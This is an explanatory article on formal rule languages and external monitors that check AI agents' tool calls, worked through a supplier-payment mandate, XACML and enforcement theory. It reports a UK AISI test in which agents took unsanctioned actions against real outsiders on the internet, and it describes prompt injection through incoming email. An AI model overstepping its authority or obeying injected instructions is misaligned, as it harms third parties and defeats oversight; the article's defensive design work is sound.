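# Formal Rule Languages for High-Consequence AI Actions

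## From a written rule to one that can stop an action

A formal rule language is a notation with fixed syntax and meaning for writing rules that a machine can evaluate. Companies already use such languages to control which employees may open which files. A newer use is with AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next step and other software carries it out. Here the rules determine whether a particular payment, deployment or message may go ahead. Most rules that organisations write for their agents are still in prose, which cannot by itself stop a payment.

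Rules matter most for high-consequence actions, meaning actions by an AI system whose harm is large and hard or impossible to undo, such as transferring money to a fraudster's account or deleting a database. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists financial transfers, infrastructure changes, software deployments, disclosures of information and the movement of physical devices. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Designers or operators should decide which actions need a person's approval, because an agent that made this decision could exempt itself from supervision. For now, the agencies recommend using agents only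 for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

A case from July 2026 shows how an agent can exceed its authority without breaking into anything. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cyber security challenge 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. One model took 17 of them. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. No agent escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment of the test. The most serious attempt failed because a person outside the institute refused to cooperate, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

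Bhushan (2026) writes in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that the agents' available capability was broader than their intended authority. The limit on that authority was only an expectation. AISI had not told the agents to keep away from outsiders, because it saw no clear need to give that instruction to models with alignment training, and it had no monitor built to block an action during the run. These numbers are not a reliable estimate of how often such failures occur, since the conditions were deliberately permissive and a faulty prompt led some agents to believe that no solution existed within the task's limits. Someone had decided that the machine might reach the internet, but no component checked what each connection was for.

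### Three places to put the rule

One simple rule is that an email assistant must not write to anyone outside the company. Even sending an email can be a high-consequence action if it has the wrong attachment, because nobody can reliably recall a sent email.

In a standards document the rule would read "the assistant MUST NOT send email to external recipients", and the capitals would carry a defined sense. Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, a short memo better known as RFC 2119, fixed that sense for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. MUST marks an absolute requirement and MUST NOT an absolute prohibition. SHOULD marks a requirement that an implementer may set aside for valid reasons in particular circumstances, after understanding and weighing the full implications. MAY marks an optional feature, which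 one vendor includes and another leaves out. (The lower-case words carry no such definition, a point that RFC 8174 later clarified, as What the Spec's *How the IETF works* notes.)

These definitions are written for human readers. Deciding whether to ignore a SHOULD takes judgment. A program would need a list of valid reasons, and authors usually write SHOULD because they have no such list. Bradner also asks authors to explain the security effects of not following a rule, because most implementers will have missed the discussion behind the specification. MUST NOT is an instruction to the people who build the assistant, before it runs. Although it looks closer to something a machine could apply, the email still goes out if they build the assistant badly. Even MAY, which resembles a permission, is about a product's features, not whether this message can be sent now.

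The rule could instead go into the prompt, the text the model receives as instructions and material. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a security framework that relies heavily on this. Operators write "codified policies" in plain English or a small formal language and keep them under version control like program code. The framework then inserts them into the model's context window, the text the model uses to produce its next step. The paper gives the example of an email assistant whose four-line policy includes rules against sending emails and against processing any email with the label "Confidential". The approach is appealing because it needs no outside service, change of architecture or retraining.

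The model that must follow the rule is also the only check on whether it did. In the A2AS illustration, the email tool returns the contents of a week's mail, ten messages carry the label, and the model leaves those ten out of its summary. By then their text may already be in its context, and the policy doesn't specify whether that counts as processing. The only sign of compliance is the model's own statement that it complied. Neelou and colleagues admit that models may misinterpret such policies or follow them only in part, and that small models may lack the reasoning depth for them. They reply that the framework's other controls provide a fallback. One of these is a certificate listing the tools and files that an agent may use, which ordinary program code enforces. The reply is reasonable, but it means relying on something other than the model to apply any rule that has to hold.

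Microsoft, which presented a control layer for agents in June 2026, also objects that a prompt instruction sits in the same stream as user input, retrieved documents, tool results and possibly an attacker's text. An incoming email can therefore contain a counter-instruction, an attack called prompt injection.

The remaining option is a monitor, a program outside the model that receives every proposed action and can block it before it takes effect. In the design of *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a denied action never reaches the tool, and the caller receives a trace of the denial or a feedback message. An attacker who fools the model still cannot get a forbidden action through, provided that the rule depends on facts the model cannot alter. But the monitor needs precise rules. "Outside the company" has to become a test on an address, and someone must decide in advance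 whether subsidiaries, contractors and the chairman's private account count as outside.

### The path of one tool call

Microsoft's control layer, the Agent Control Specification, uses almost exactly this email rule as its worked example, so readers can follow one call from proposal to log.

The model proposes an action by producing a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool (send_email) and its arguments (the recipient's address and the text). At this point, the tool has not run.

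Software around the model then intercepts the call. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) describes the usual places: a wrapper inside the agent's own program, a gateway in front of the server that offers the tools, a proxy on the network path, and a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. In Shaw's system, the wrapper receives every argument but no network destination, while the proxy receives the destination but only the top-level fields of the message body. The proxy therefore cannot enforce a rule about a deeply nested argument.

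The tool call alone rarely provides enough information, so the host program, which runs the agent, next gathers facts into what Microsoft calls a snapshot. The snapshot includes who is acting and in which role, earlier tool calls, the sensitivity of the data handled so far, and any approvals. Classifiers or outside services may add findings, such as whether the text contains personal data.

The policy engine then reads the recipient, finds an external address and returns "deny". Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* allows five verdicts: "allow"; "deny"; "warn", which lets the action proceed but records a warning; "escalate", which sends the action to an approval system; and "transform", which replaces the content with an altered version, such as a redacted one. The host must then enforce the verdict, in this case by not sending the email.

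In security engineering, the decision point evaluates the rules and the enforcement point carries out the verdict. In Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the policy engine is the decision point and the host is the enforcement point. This separation lets a compliance team change a rule without modifying the agent. Older architectures put the enforcement point between a user and a resource, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it on the tool call, so that it can stop an agent with lawful access to data from placing an order or moving funds, a check the AISI test lacked.

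A verdict is only a message, so it cannot stop an action by itself. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, stress that an "allow" verdict does not show that the action needed it to run. No rule language can close off other routes to the mail server or the bank, so the organisation has to do that itself.

The log comes last in the list, though not always last in time. Suppose the monitor allows a $450 refund, the agent pays it, and the database crashes before saving the record. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) uses this example to argue that a system should save the record before releasing the decision, and return an error if the save fails. Shaw built a decision point on that principle and injected 13 kinds of fault into it and the services it depends on, including crashes, freezes and full storage. Over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, no decision that reached a client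 was missing from the log. A control version, which confirmed records before they were safely on disk, lost seven decisions in five runs. Its log still passed the tamper check, because removing the newest entries from a chain of records leaves a shorter but valid chain.

The safe order adds delay. On a laptop at low load, writing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision. A logged decision also does not prove to an auditor that the action ran. In the fault runs, 4,548 logged decisions reached the client after its deadline, and another 287 were for requests that never got an answer.

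### When the monitor or a fact is missing

When a fact is missing or the enforcement point cannot reach the monitor, a system can fail closed, which means refusing the action, or fail open, which means letting it run, perhaps with an alert. Agent Governance Toolkit specifies a strict form of failing closed, in which every runtime failure returns "deny". ASD's ACSC and its partners want agents to stop and escalate to a person in uncertain situations.

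Failing closed seems the better choice for high-consequence actions, since a late payment usually costs less than a wrong one that can't be recovered. But it also means that a crashed database halts all the agent's work, which could lose vendors customers. The system in Shaw's experiments fails open by default. If an administrator switches a role to "enforce" without changing that default, the rule holds only until the first outage.

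Missing facts are harder to handle than a missing monitor, because the monitor can still return a verdict without them. When the store of call counters is unavailable, Shaw's decision point makes no decision for roles in the strictest setting. For all other roles, it treats the counters as zero and records the affected rules as "not evaluated", so a limit of three calls a minute has no effect. How a missing fact is handled is therefore part of a rule's meaning, and a language that leaves this to each product leaves the rule partly undefined.

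### Rules that depend on the past

The email rule is stateless, meaning that the current request is enough to decide it. Many rules that people want for agents are stateful, meaning that they also depend on what happened before. Microsoft gives the example of a chat service credential that is harmless while the agent posts meeting summaries but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Conventional access control can check whether the credential may call the service, but not whether the call is still safe given what the agent has read.

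*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) formalizes the mechanism. The monitor keeps a state *s*, which holds the facts about the past that the policy needs. When the agent proposes a tool call *t*, the monitor suspends it and computes the state that would result, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*). It then applies the policy Π to *s′*. If Π(*s′*) = Block, the monitor discards *s′*, keeps *s* and returns feedback to the agent. If Π(*s′*) = Allow, the tool runs and *s′* becomes the current state. In the email case, reading the confidential document would set a flag in *s*, and Π would return Block for any state that combines the flag with a message to an outsider.

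Microsoft's engine keeps no state, so the host must supply the relevant history in every snapshot. Anyone can therefore rerun a decision later from the same inputs and expect the same verdict. But if the host omits the confidential document from the history, the engine returns "allow" and reports no error.

### What a standard would add

A company can build a good monitor around its own rule format, but a standard becomes useful when a rule has to work in more than one product. According to Microsoft, organisations now rewrite the same policy for every agent framework they use, and their security teams have no single place to write or audit it. With a common format, the same rule and the same facts should give the same verdict everywhere.

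Conformance tests feed stored requests to each product and compare its verdicts with the expected ones. Microsoft runs such tests across versions of its software for different programming languages and reports identical results. Those versions share one core engine, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Agreement would be much stronger evidence if separate teams had written the engines from the specification alone.

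Sharing an engine does not guarantee agreement either. Shaw sent the same requests through the four interception points of a single system, all connected to one decision point. In 1,865 comparisons per run, the decisions, reasons and records matched those of the wrapper. The exception was a request for 10³⁰ search results. A policy capped the number at 100, so the request should have failed at all four points, but it failed at only three. The hook for coding agents could not convert so large an integer and never consulted the decision point. In a fail-closed session it refused the call but left no decision record. In a fail-open session it did not stop the call, and only a counter of evidence gaps went up. The hand-written tests had missed this, but some of the 1,360 machine-generated tests caught it. Shaw built the system under test and makes no claim about others, but a fairly general lesson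 for a standard is that its tests must cover the whole path of a call, including odd inputs, and not just the engine.

Even when two well-designed systems agree on every rule, they may disagree on other points. Wu and colleagues list several, including which object someone authorised, which evidence the decision required, when a decision goes stale, and whether an earlier approval covers a later version of the action. For example, two systems may disagree on whether a manager's approval of a 900-euro payment still stands after the agent corrects the amount to 950. Wu and colleagues publish test cases for such questions. Their own software passed all 34 fixed cases and 15 further checks, but they leave it to future studies to test whether independently developed products agree.

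Auditors and regulators have an interest here too. Shaw notes that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events. But an entry such as "allowed under policy version 12" helps an auditor only if the auditor can read version 12 and work out what it forbade. With private formats, the auditor has to learn a new notation for every vendor. ASD's ACSC and its partners list immature standards among the factors that amplify the risks of agents. The *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, from the software security community OWASP, is meant to let operators move rules from one agent framework to another. Drafts at the IETF and work at NIST, the US standards agency, address related parts of the problem.

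Microsoft's specification fixes when checks happen, the format of the facts they receive and the verdicts they can return. The rules themselves can be written in Rego or Cedar, two existing policy languages, or in a format the user chooses. So the meaning of "external", or the moment an approval expires, still depends on the rule language and the names the rule's author chose. A company that wanted to give an agent an eight-clause mandate for paying suppliers would have to settle such questions for each clause.

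## What the language would have to express

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers under the mandate below. Each clause is written in ordinary business prose, and each requires a different feature of a rule language.

| Clause | Rule | Feature it demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay only suppliers on the approved register. | Request attributes |
| 2 | Pay at most 5,000 euros in total in any 24 hours. | Running totals |
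| 3 | A transfer above 2,500 euros needs approval, for that payee and amount and within the previous hour, by someone other than the requester. | History and separation of duties |
| 4 | Make no transfer whose payee details come from an unverified document. | Provenance |
| 5 | Report every transfer to the finance officer within five minutes. | Obligations |
| 6 | The finance officer may waive the daily limit in an emergency, but a court freezing order overrides any waiver. | Exceptions and precedence |
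| 7 | If a fact is missing or the monitor is down, no money moves. | Defaults |
| 8 | The payment must serve a legitimate business purpose. | Judgment |

### From clauses to conditions

To apply the register rule (clause 1), the monitor compares the payee in the proposed transfer with a list. The company still has to choose which field identifies a supplier. If it chooses the name, an invoice with a registered supplier's name and a fraudster's account number will pass.

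The daily limit (clause 2) depends on earlier payments. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses a similar rule as a running example. Its monitor keeps a counter for each recipient and each day, and allows a transfer of *v* only if *spent* + *v* ≤ *c*, where *c* is the cap. If the limit applies per calendar day, an agent could pay 5,000 euros at 23:59 and another 5,000 two minutes later. Applying the limit to any 24-hour period prevents this, but the monitor has to store the time of every recent payment so that old ones can drop out of the total. It also needs a clock that the agent cannot change. If several agents share the limit, they need a shared total. With 2,000 euros already spent, two 2,000-euro transfers proposed at the same moment could both pass if neither check counts the other.

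For approvals (clause 3), the language must compare a past approval with the present request on payee, amount, time and person. The word "requester" is ambiguous when an agent acts for an employee. If it means the agent, the employee who asked for the payment could also approve it. The threshold also lets an agent pay a 5,000-euro invoice without approval, as two transfers of 2,500 euros, while staying within the daily limit. A company that wants to prevent this needs another rule, perhaps one based on the total per invoice.

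A transfer request contains an account number but not its source. The provenance rule (clause 4) therefore needs a label that records the source document and whether anyone verified it. The label has to stay with the number when the model copies it into a summary or passes it to another tool.

The reporting duty (clause 5) arises because the monitor allowed a transfer, so the monitor's answer has to include more than "allow". *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) has outcomes much like Microsoft's verdicts, but its policy function returns each one with a possibly empty set of obligations. The language has to state who owes each obligation, what fulfills it, and when it is due.

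Under the waiver clause (clause 6), a waiver permits a payment that the daily limit forbids, and a freezing order forbids it again. The common precedence rule "deny wins" gives the wrong result here because the daily limit would also override the waiver. An author can avoid this by writing the exception into the limit, so that it refuses a payment if the total exceeds 5,000 euros and no waiver is in force. "Deny wins" then handles the freezing order correctly. Alternatively, the language could let authors rank rules. The waiver covers only the daily limit, so a 6,000-euro emergency payment still needs approval under clause 3. What counts as an emergency is a matter of judgment, but the mandate leaves that to the finance officer, so the monitor only has to check that the officer issued the waiver.

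Clause 7 requires the system to fail closed when a fact is missing and when the monitor is down. The language can help only with the missing fact. If the feed of court orders is offline, an engine that treats missing data as "no order" will apply the rule "refuse if a freezing order exists" and allow the payment. If the monitor is down, nothing evaluates the rules, so the payment system has to refuse any transfer that lacks a positive verdict.

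The question in clause 8 can't be answered from any field in the request because "legitimate" is an open-textured term, meaning that applying it requires case-by-case judgment.

### Delegation, revocation and rule versions

The mandate assumes one agent, fixed permissions and one set of rules, and a real deployment would probably have none of these for long.

An agent that handles purchasing may ask a second agent to make the payment. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) argues that agents strain traditional policy engines, which bind rules to fixed identities, because agents create sub-agents, hand over capabilities and represent different people at different times. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives a rule that permits an action only if every party in the delegation chain holds a certain capability. Languages built for a single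 requester do not natively express this rule. Delegation also weakens the approval clause. If a manager's assistant agent starts the payment through two intermediaries, a simple comparison of names will accept the manager as "someone other than the requester".

Revocation takes rights away while the agent is working. The *Five-Plane* architecture calls for a directive that removes a capability for the rest of a session. Unlike an ordinary verdict, which decides only the current request, this directive changes the answer to every later request. For the mandate, the language would also have to specify whether a manager can withdraw an approval during the hour it is valid.

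Rule versions matter when the company changes the mandate. Suppose it lowers the daily limit to 3,000 euros at noon, when the agent has already paid 4,000. The old version allowed those payments, and an auditor needs to know which version applied to each payment. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore includes the rule version in every decision, along with the result, the justification and the obligations. The language also needs separate dates for when a rule is published and when it takes effect, because a company may load a new legal requirement months before it applies.

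### A rule as a function of the path

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, offer a general model for rules that depend on the past, which they call "policies on paths". An agent's path is the sequence of steps it has completed on a task. Each step has a type (a call to a language model, a call to a tool, or a delegation to another agent), an input and an output. A policy is then a function

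π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where *A* is the agent with its registered details, *P* is the path so far, *s* is the proposed next action, and Σ is the state that the organisation shares across all its agents. The proposed action has a type and an input but no output yet. The result is the probability that carrying out *s* would violate the policy. Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic, so that auditors can rerun it.

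Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action. It returns 0 if the type is on the agent's list of allowed actions and 1 otherwise. This could decide whether the agent may make transfers at all, but the register check needs the action's input, which includes the payee. The approval clause also needs *P*, and a daily limit that covers several agents needs Σ.

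In practice the monitor keeps a running state instead of the whole path. For the mandate, that state would hold transfers from the last 24 hours, current approvals, provenance labels, and any waiver or freezing order.

The model does not explicitly represent the time, although clauses 2, 3 and 5 all depend on it. Kaptein and colleagues treat a rule on operating hours as depending only on *A*, so that the engine can check it once before the task begins. But a task that starts at 16:55 may still be making payments at 17:30. Their sample approval policy is also too weak for clause 3. It checks only that an approval appears somewhere on the path, so an approval for one supplier would permit a payment to another. Both faults are easy to fix within the model by adding the time to Σ and comparing the approval's details with *s*.

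The use of probabilities is harder to defend. If π₁, π₂ and so on are the scores of the separate policies, the engine combines them as

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

Ten policies that each return 0.1 give *v* ≈ 0.65, which could block an action that no single policy would have blocked. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this effect, and also that the scores in their company's own engine are severity ratings not yet calibrated against real violations. The formula also treats violations as independent, but violations of overlapping rules are not. These problems matter little for the first seven clauses, since each score can be 0 or 1 and a single 1 makes *v* equal to 1. Only the legitimate-purpose clause would naturally produce an intermediate score. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

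### A third verdict for missing evidence

Clause 7 stops a payment when a fact is missing, but does not specify what happens to the request afterwards. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) uses a third verdict, "review", which holds the request for a person to decide, much as Microsoft's "escalate" does. Its engine returns "deny" if any matching rule denies the request. Otherwise it returns "review" if a matching rule requires it, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches. It returns "allow" only when none of these conditions holds. Evidence has types, so ten weak documents cannot replace the one approved record that a rule requires.

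This fits the mandate because the money stays where it is while the request waits. But if a reviewer takes 90 minutes to resolve a provenance question, the approval under clause 3 will have expired, and the monitor has to check every clause again before it releases the payment.

On 60,000 synthetic cases, VeriWeave allowed nothing that the answer key marked for denial or review. The key encodes the same evidence and review rules as the system, so the result mainly confirms that the software works as designed. A separate test used 150 invented scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. Two people labelled them independently, without seeing any system's answers, and agreed that 80 should be allowed, 20 reviewed and 50 denied. VeriWeave again made no false allows, but it sent 30 of the 80 permissible cases to review. Engines for Rego and Cedar, running equivalent policies, had the same score and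 type of error, so the unnecessary reviews probably came from the rules and not from VeriWeave's engine. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, made only four errors and no false allows. Only 70 cases called for review or denial, so the test could have missed a false-allow rate of a few percent in any of these systems.

Unnecessary reviews cost money and can also reduce safety. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that when a policy sends too many low-risk cases to people, teams may bypass the check or approve requests mechanically.

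### What a monitor can enforce by refusing

Monitors cannot enforce some rules, even precise ones. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program run and halt it when it is about to break a rule. He showed that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some "bad thing" never happens.

1. The monitor sees one run of the program, not all the runs that might have occurred. The rule must therefore be one that each run obeys or breaks by itself.
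2. The monitor cannot see the future. If a partial run already breaks the rule, the monitor has to stop it, even if later steps might have put things right, because the program could end at that point. So once a run has broken the rule, no continuation can repair it.
3. The monitor has to act after a finite number of steps. Every run that breaks the rule must therefore do so at some definite point.

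A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property. A liveness property, by contrast, is a rule that any finite run can still go on to satisfy. One example is "Every approved invoice eventually gets paid." However long the supplier has waited, the payment could still come, so the monitor can never identify a violation. Halting the agent wouldn't get the supplier paid either.

Ray proves a version for agents whose actions cannot be undone. If a monitor gets exact answers to the questions in the rules and decides before each action, it can enforce exactly those safety properties whose permitted histories its memory can recognise, except for a rule that no run can satisfy. Letting the monitor replace a proposed action with another does not allow it to enforce any more properties.

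The register, the daily limit and the approval rule are all safety properties, and a monitor with the right facts can enforce them by refusing transfers. The same goes for the freezing order. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor cannot stop a court from issuing an order, but it can refuse every transfer after the order arrives. The missing-fact half of clause 7 works the same way. The other half depends on the assumption in Schneider's model that the monitor is running and controls the program.

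Provenance fails the first condition if clause 4 means that an unverified document had no influence on the payee details. Whether an invoice influenced the account number depends on what the agent would have done with a different invoice, and a single run cannot show that. Schneider notes that monitors said to control information flow actually enforce a stricter rule. For the mandate, one such rule would refuse any account number with a label from an unverified document, and a broader one would refuse all transfers after the agent has opened such a document. Both rules are enforceable but block some harmless payments, such as when an unverified invoice merely repeats the number already on the register.

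### Why the reporting duty needs a monitor that can act

"Report every transfer eventually" would be a liveness property. The five-minute deadline in clause 5 makes this a safety property, because a violation now happens at a definite moment. A monitor that can only refuse actions still cannot enforce the rule, because it cannot stop the deadline from passing.

Basin and colleagues prove this for a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. Their argument applies to the mandate if each passing minute is treated as an event called a tick. A transfer followed by five ticks and no report still complies, because the report could come at that moment, so the monitor has to accept this history. It then cannot refuse the sixth tick, which breaks the rule. The monitor could have refused the transfer at the start, but then it would also have stopped agents that report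 on time. That would violate transparency, the requirement that a monitor not interfere with compliant runs.

A monitor that works by refusing actions can enforce the related rule that the agent may not make a new transfer until it has reported the last one. In a similar example from Schneider, a seller who has taken payment may take no action except to deliver the service. The seller can still do nothing, just as the agent might never report its final transfer to the finance officer.

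More powerful monitors can insert actions of their own and suppress the program's. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) model such a monitor as an edit automaton and prove that it can enforce every reasonable safety property and some liveness properties. The monitor holds back the program's actions while letting the program run as if they had gone through, then releases them once the whole sequence is valid. It could enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" by holding each payment until the agent proposes the confirmation.

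The pretence works only when the program does not need to see the action's outside effect. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and waits for a reply. The monitor cannot fake the sending, because no reply would come. A bank transfer has the same problem if the agent needs the bank's receipt to continue. Ray uses the payment-and-confirmation rule to show the limit of a monitor that must decide before each irreversible payment. Nobody can retract the payment once it goes out, but blocking it would stop an agent that was about to confirm.

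For the reporting duty, however, the monitor only has to send the report and doesn't need to hold back the payment. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2022) uses a logic that describes events and the time between them. It sorts events into those a monitor can suppress, those it can cause and those it can only observe. In its example, a monitor can close doors or keep them closed, but it cannot hold them open or control when people knock. One rule requires every opened door to close within five time units. In a sample run, door 1 opens at time 0 and is still open at time 5, so the monitor closes it. Clause 5 has the same form, with "make transfer" in place of "open door" and "send report" in place of "close door".

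The monitor in that design reacts when new events reach it, so a payment monitor would need its own clock to wake it before the five minutes are over, in case no event arrives. It would also have to decide how long to wait. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), which applies these ideas to European data protection law, calls a policy transparently enforceable if a monitor can guarantee compliance while intervening only when a violation would otherwise follow. By that definition, the monitor should wait until the last moment in case the agent files the report itself. Sending the report at once is safer, and at worst the finance officer gets two reports.

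Even a monitor that can act can only ensure that a report is sent, not that it arrives. If the mandate requires the report to be received, the officer's system has to return proof, such as the digitally signed credential that *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes storing with each obligation and its deadline.

Hublet and colleagues also show that no algorithm can decide, for every rule in their broad language, whether a monitor could enforce it. But they identify a restricted form that a program can check from a rule's structure. In this form, every description of a violation must include either an event that the monitor can suppress or the absence of an event that it can cause. Every enforceable rule in the broad language has an equivalent in this form, although a person may have to find it. A standard could therefore require authors to declare which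 events a monitor can suppress or cause, and have tools reject any rule outside the restricted form. If a company declared that its monitor could not send reports, the tool would flag clause 5 before the agent made its first payment.

### Why legitimate purpose defeats a monitor without judgment

Clause 8 has the form of a safety property, since an illegitimate payment would be a definite bad event, but the monitor has no exact test for recognising one. The enforcement theorems assume that someone or something correctly answers the questions in a rule, and no database does this for "legitimate business purpose".

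A company could use a judge, such as a language model that scores each payment. Ray shows that, for any fixed information, each rate of missed violations has a minimum rate of wrongly blocked payments, which no combination of models using that information can beat. A judge given the purchase order and the delivery note may outperform one given only the transfer. A fraudster can also try repeatedly. If a judge independently misses 5% of illegitimate payments, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

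Testing the judge on old payments does not fully show how it will perform in use, because a refusal changes what the agent does next. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a monitor and have equally accurate judges. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation.

Ray also calibrated 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attack goals. With a target of at most 5% missed attacks, every judge blocked everything, largely because the sample was small. Each calibration half contained only 17 or 18 attacks, and the method needs at least 19 to certify a 5% rate, even for a perfect judge. At a 10% target, the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. A company would need many labelled examples of illegitimate payments before it could put a credible number on clause 8, and most companies presumably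 have few.

The alternative is to have a person decide. Clause 8 then becomes an approval rule like clause 3, and the monitor can ensure that someone made the judgment but not that it was right.

### Rules that a tool can analyse

Before switching on a set of rules, its author would want to know whether it can ever block anything, and whether a mistake has left a clause without effect. Ray proves that no tool can answer the first question for every rule set if the language has two counters that rules can increase, decrease and test for zero. The question is decidable, though possibly slow to compute, in a language where counters can only increase and rules can compare them only with constants. That language can still express spending caps per recipient and a ban on sending anything after a user revokes access.

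A limit per calendar day fits these restrictions if a trusted clock assigns each payment to its day. The mandate's rolling 24-hour limit does not fit directly, because old payments have to drop out of the total. Other methods may be able to analyse it, but Ray's guarantee does not cover it. The company could regain the guarantee by switching to calendar days, but that would reopen the gap around midnight.

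## XACML and AuthZEN, two general standards for access decisions

XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language) is a standard language for access rules. OASIS, a standards consortium, approved version 1.0 in 2003. The language was meant to help large enterprises manage security rules that come from their finance, legal and personnel departments and are enforced in mail servers, web servers and remote-access systems. If staff configure each system separately, changing a rule is expensive and unreliable, and nobody can see the whole policy. People now make similar complaints about agent policies. Version 3.0 followed in 2013, and its corrected text is OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017).

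### Rules, policies and four results

A XACML rule has an effect (Permit or Deny) and up to two tests, called the target and the condition. The target is a simple match on attributes of the request, such as "the action is a transfer", and it helps an engine find the relevant rules quickly. The condition is a full logical expression that can add numbers, compare dates or compare one attribute with another. If all its tests succeed, the rule returns its effect. If one is false, the rule returns NotApplicable, so a Permit rule that doesn't match does not deny the request. If the engine cannot evaluate a test, for instance because a required attribute is missing, the rule returns Indeterminate.

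A policy groups rules under its own target and specifies a combining algorithm, which turns the rules' separate results into one. A policy set does the same for policies and other policy sets. The legal and finance departments can therefore each keep their own policy while the company decides how to combine the two. The decision point returns one of the same four results for the whole structure.

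### One transfer, several verdicts

Suppose rule A permits transfers to suppliers on the approved register, and rule B denies every transfer while a court freezing order is in force. If an agent proposes to pay a registered supplier during a freeze, both rules apply, and the combining algorithm determines the decision.

| Combining algorithm | Freezing order in force | Status of the order missing |
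|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Indeterminate |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit |
| First-applicable, A listed first | Permit | Permit |
| First-applicable, B listed first | Deny | Indeterminate |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit |

The last column assumes that the feed of court orders is offline and that rule B marks the order's status as a required attribute, so B returns Indeterminate. Under deny-overrides, the engine records that B could only have denied. If B had worked, it might have overridden A's Permit, so the combined result is Indeterminate. If a second Permit rule had failed instead, the result would have been Permit, because that rule could not have changed the outcome.

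Deny-unless-permit sounds cautious, and OASIS recommends it for the top of a policy structure because it always gives a definite Permit or Deny. But it returns Permit as soon as any rule permits, so it ignores rule B when both rules sit in the same policy. The safe arrangement is to put A and B in an inner policy under deny-overrides and wrap that policy in an outer set under deny-unless-permit. The inner policy then returns Indeterminate when the feed is offline, and the outer set turns this into Deny. (Cedar, a newer policy language, has one fixed conflict rule and so spares authors the choice.)

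The default setting for missing attributes is more dangerous. Unless the policy author marks an attribute as required, the engine treats a missing one as an empty collection of values, which a target never matches. Rule B then becomes NotApplicable, deny-overrides returns Permit, and the payment goes through during a freeze. In XACML, one forgotten flag is enough to cause this failure, which clause 7 of the payment mandate should prevent.

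Even a correct Indeterminate may not stop a payment. The standard describes three kinds of enforcement point. A deny-biased one refuses everything except a Permit, and a permit-biased one allows everything except a Deny. For the basic kind, behaviour after NotApplicable or Indeterminate is "undefined", so two conforming products could treat the same policy and facts differently. Indeterminate can still be more useful than a plain refusal, because the response may list the missing attributes and the enforcement point may ask again with them added. A payment gateway could then fetch an approval record instead of abandoning the transfer.

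### Two clauses of the mandate in ALFA

XACML is wordy. The standard's simplest example lets anyone with a company email address do anything, and it takes 39 lines of XML. The Abbreviated Language for Authorization (ALFA) is a shorter notation for the same kind of policy. In the style of the sample policy in webfarmr.eu's *Abbreviated Language For Authorization (ALFA)*, clauses 1 and 5 would look roughly like this, without the declarations of attribute and obligation names:

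```
policy supplierPayments {
  target clause action.actionId == "transfer"
  apply denyUnlessPermit
  rule registeredSupplier {
    target clause payee.registerStatus == "approved"
    permit
  }
  on permit {
    obligation reportTransfer {
      recipient = "finance-officer"
      withinMinutes = 5
    }
  }
}
```

The register rule (clause 1) is easy to write in XACML. If the register has no entry for the payee, the rule does not apply and the policy returns Deny. The company still has to choose whether the lookup behind *registerStatus* uses the supplier's name or its account number.

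For the reporting duty (clause 5), the policy attaches an obligation to the Permit. An enforcement point may allow the transfer only if it understands the obligation and "can and will discharge" it, so a gateway with no function called *reportTransfer* must refuse the payment. Obligations can also accompany a Deny, but the same wording then leaves a basic enforcement point with no defined course of action if it cannot carry out the obligation. XACML also has "advice", which an enforcement point may ignore.

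The standard defines no obligations of its own, so the meaning of *reportTransfer* and *withinMinutes* depends on a "bilateral agreement" between the policy's author and the enforcement point. If the company moved this file to another vendor's gateway, every payment would stop until the new vendor had built the same function. The decision point only passes the deadline along as a number. In the standard's data flow, the enforcement point fulfils obligations before it grants access, but a completed transfer can only be reported afterwards. The gateway can therefore only commit to sending the report, and the decision point does not check that it was sent. Languages made for duties, such as ODRL, LegalRuleML and Rei, deal more directly with deadlines and waivers.

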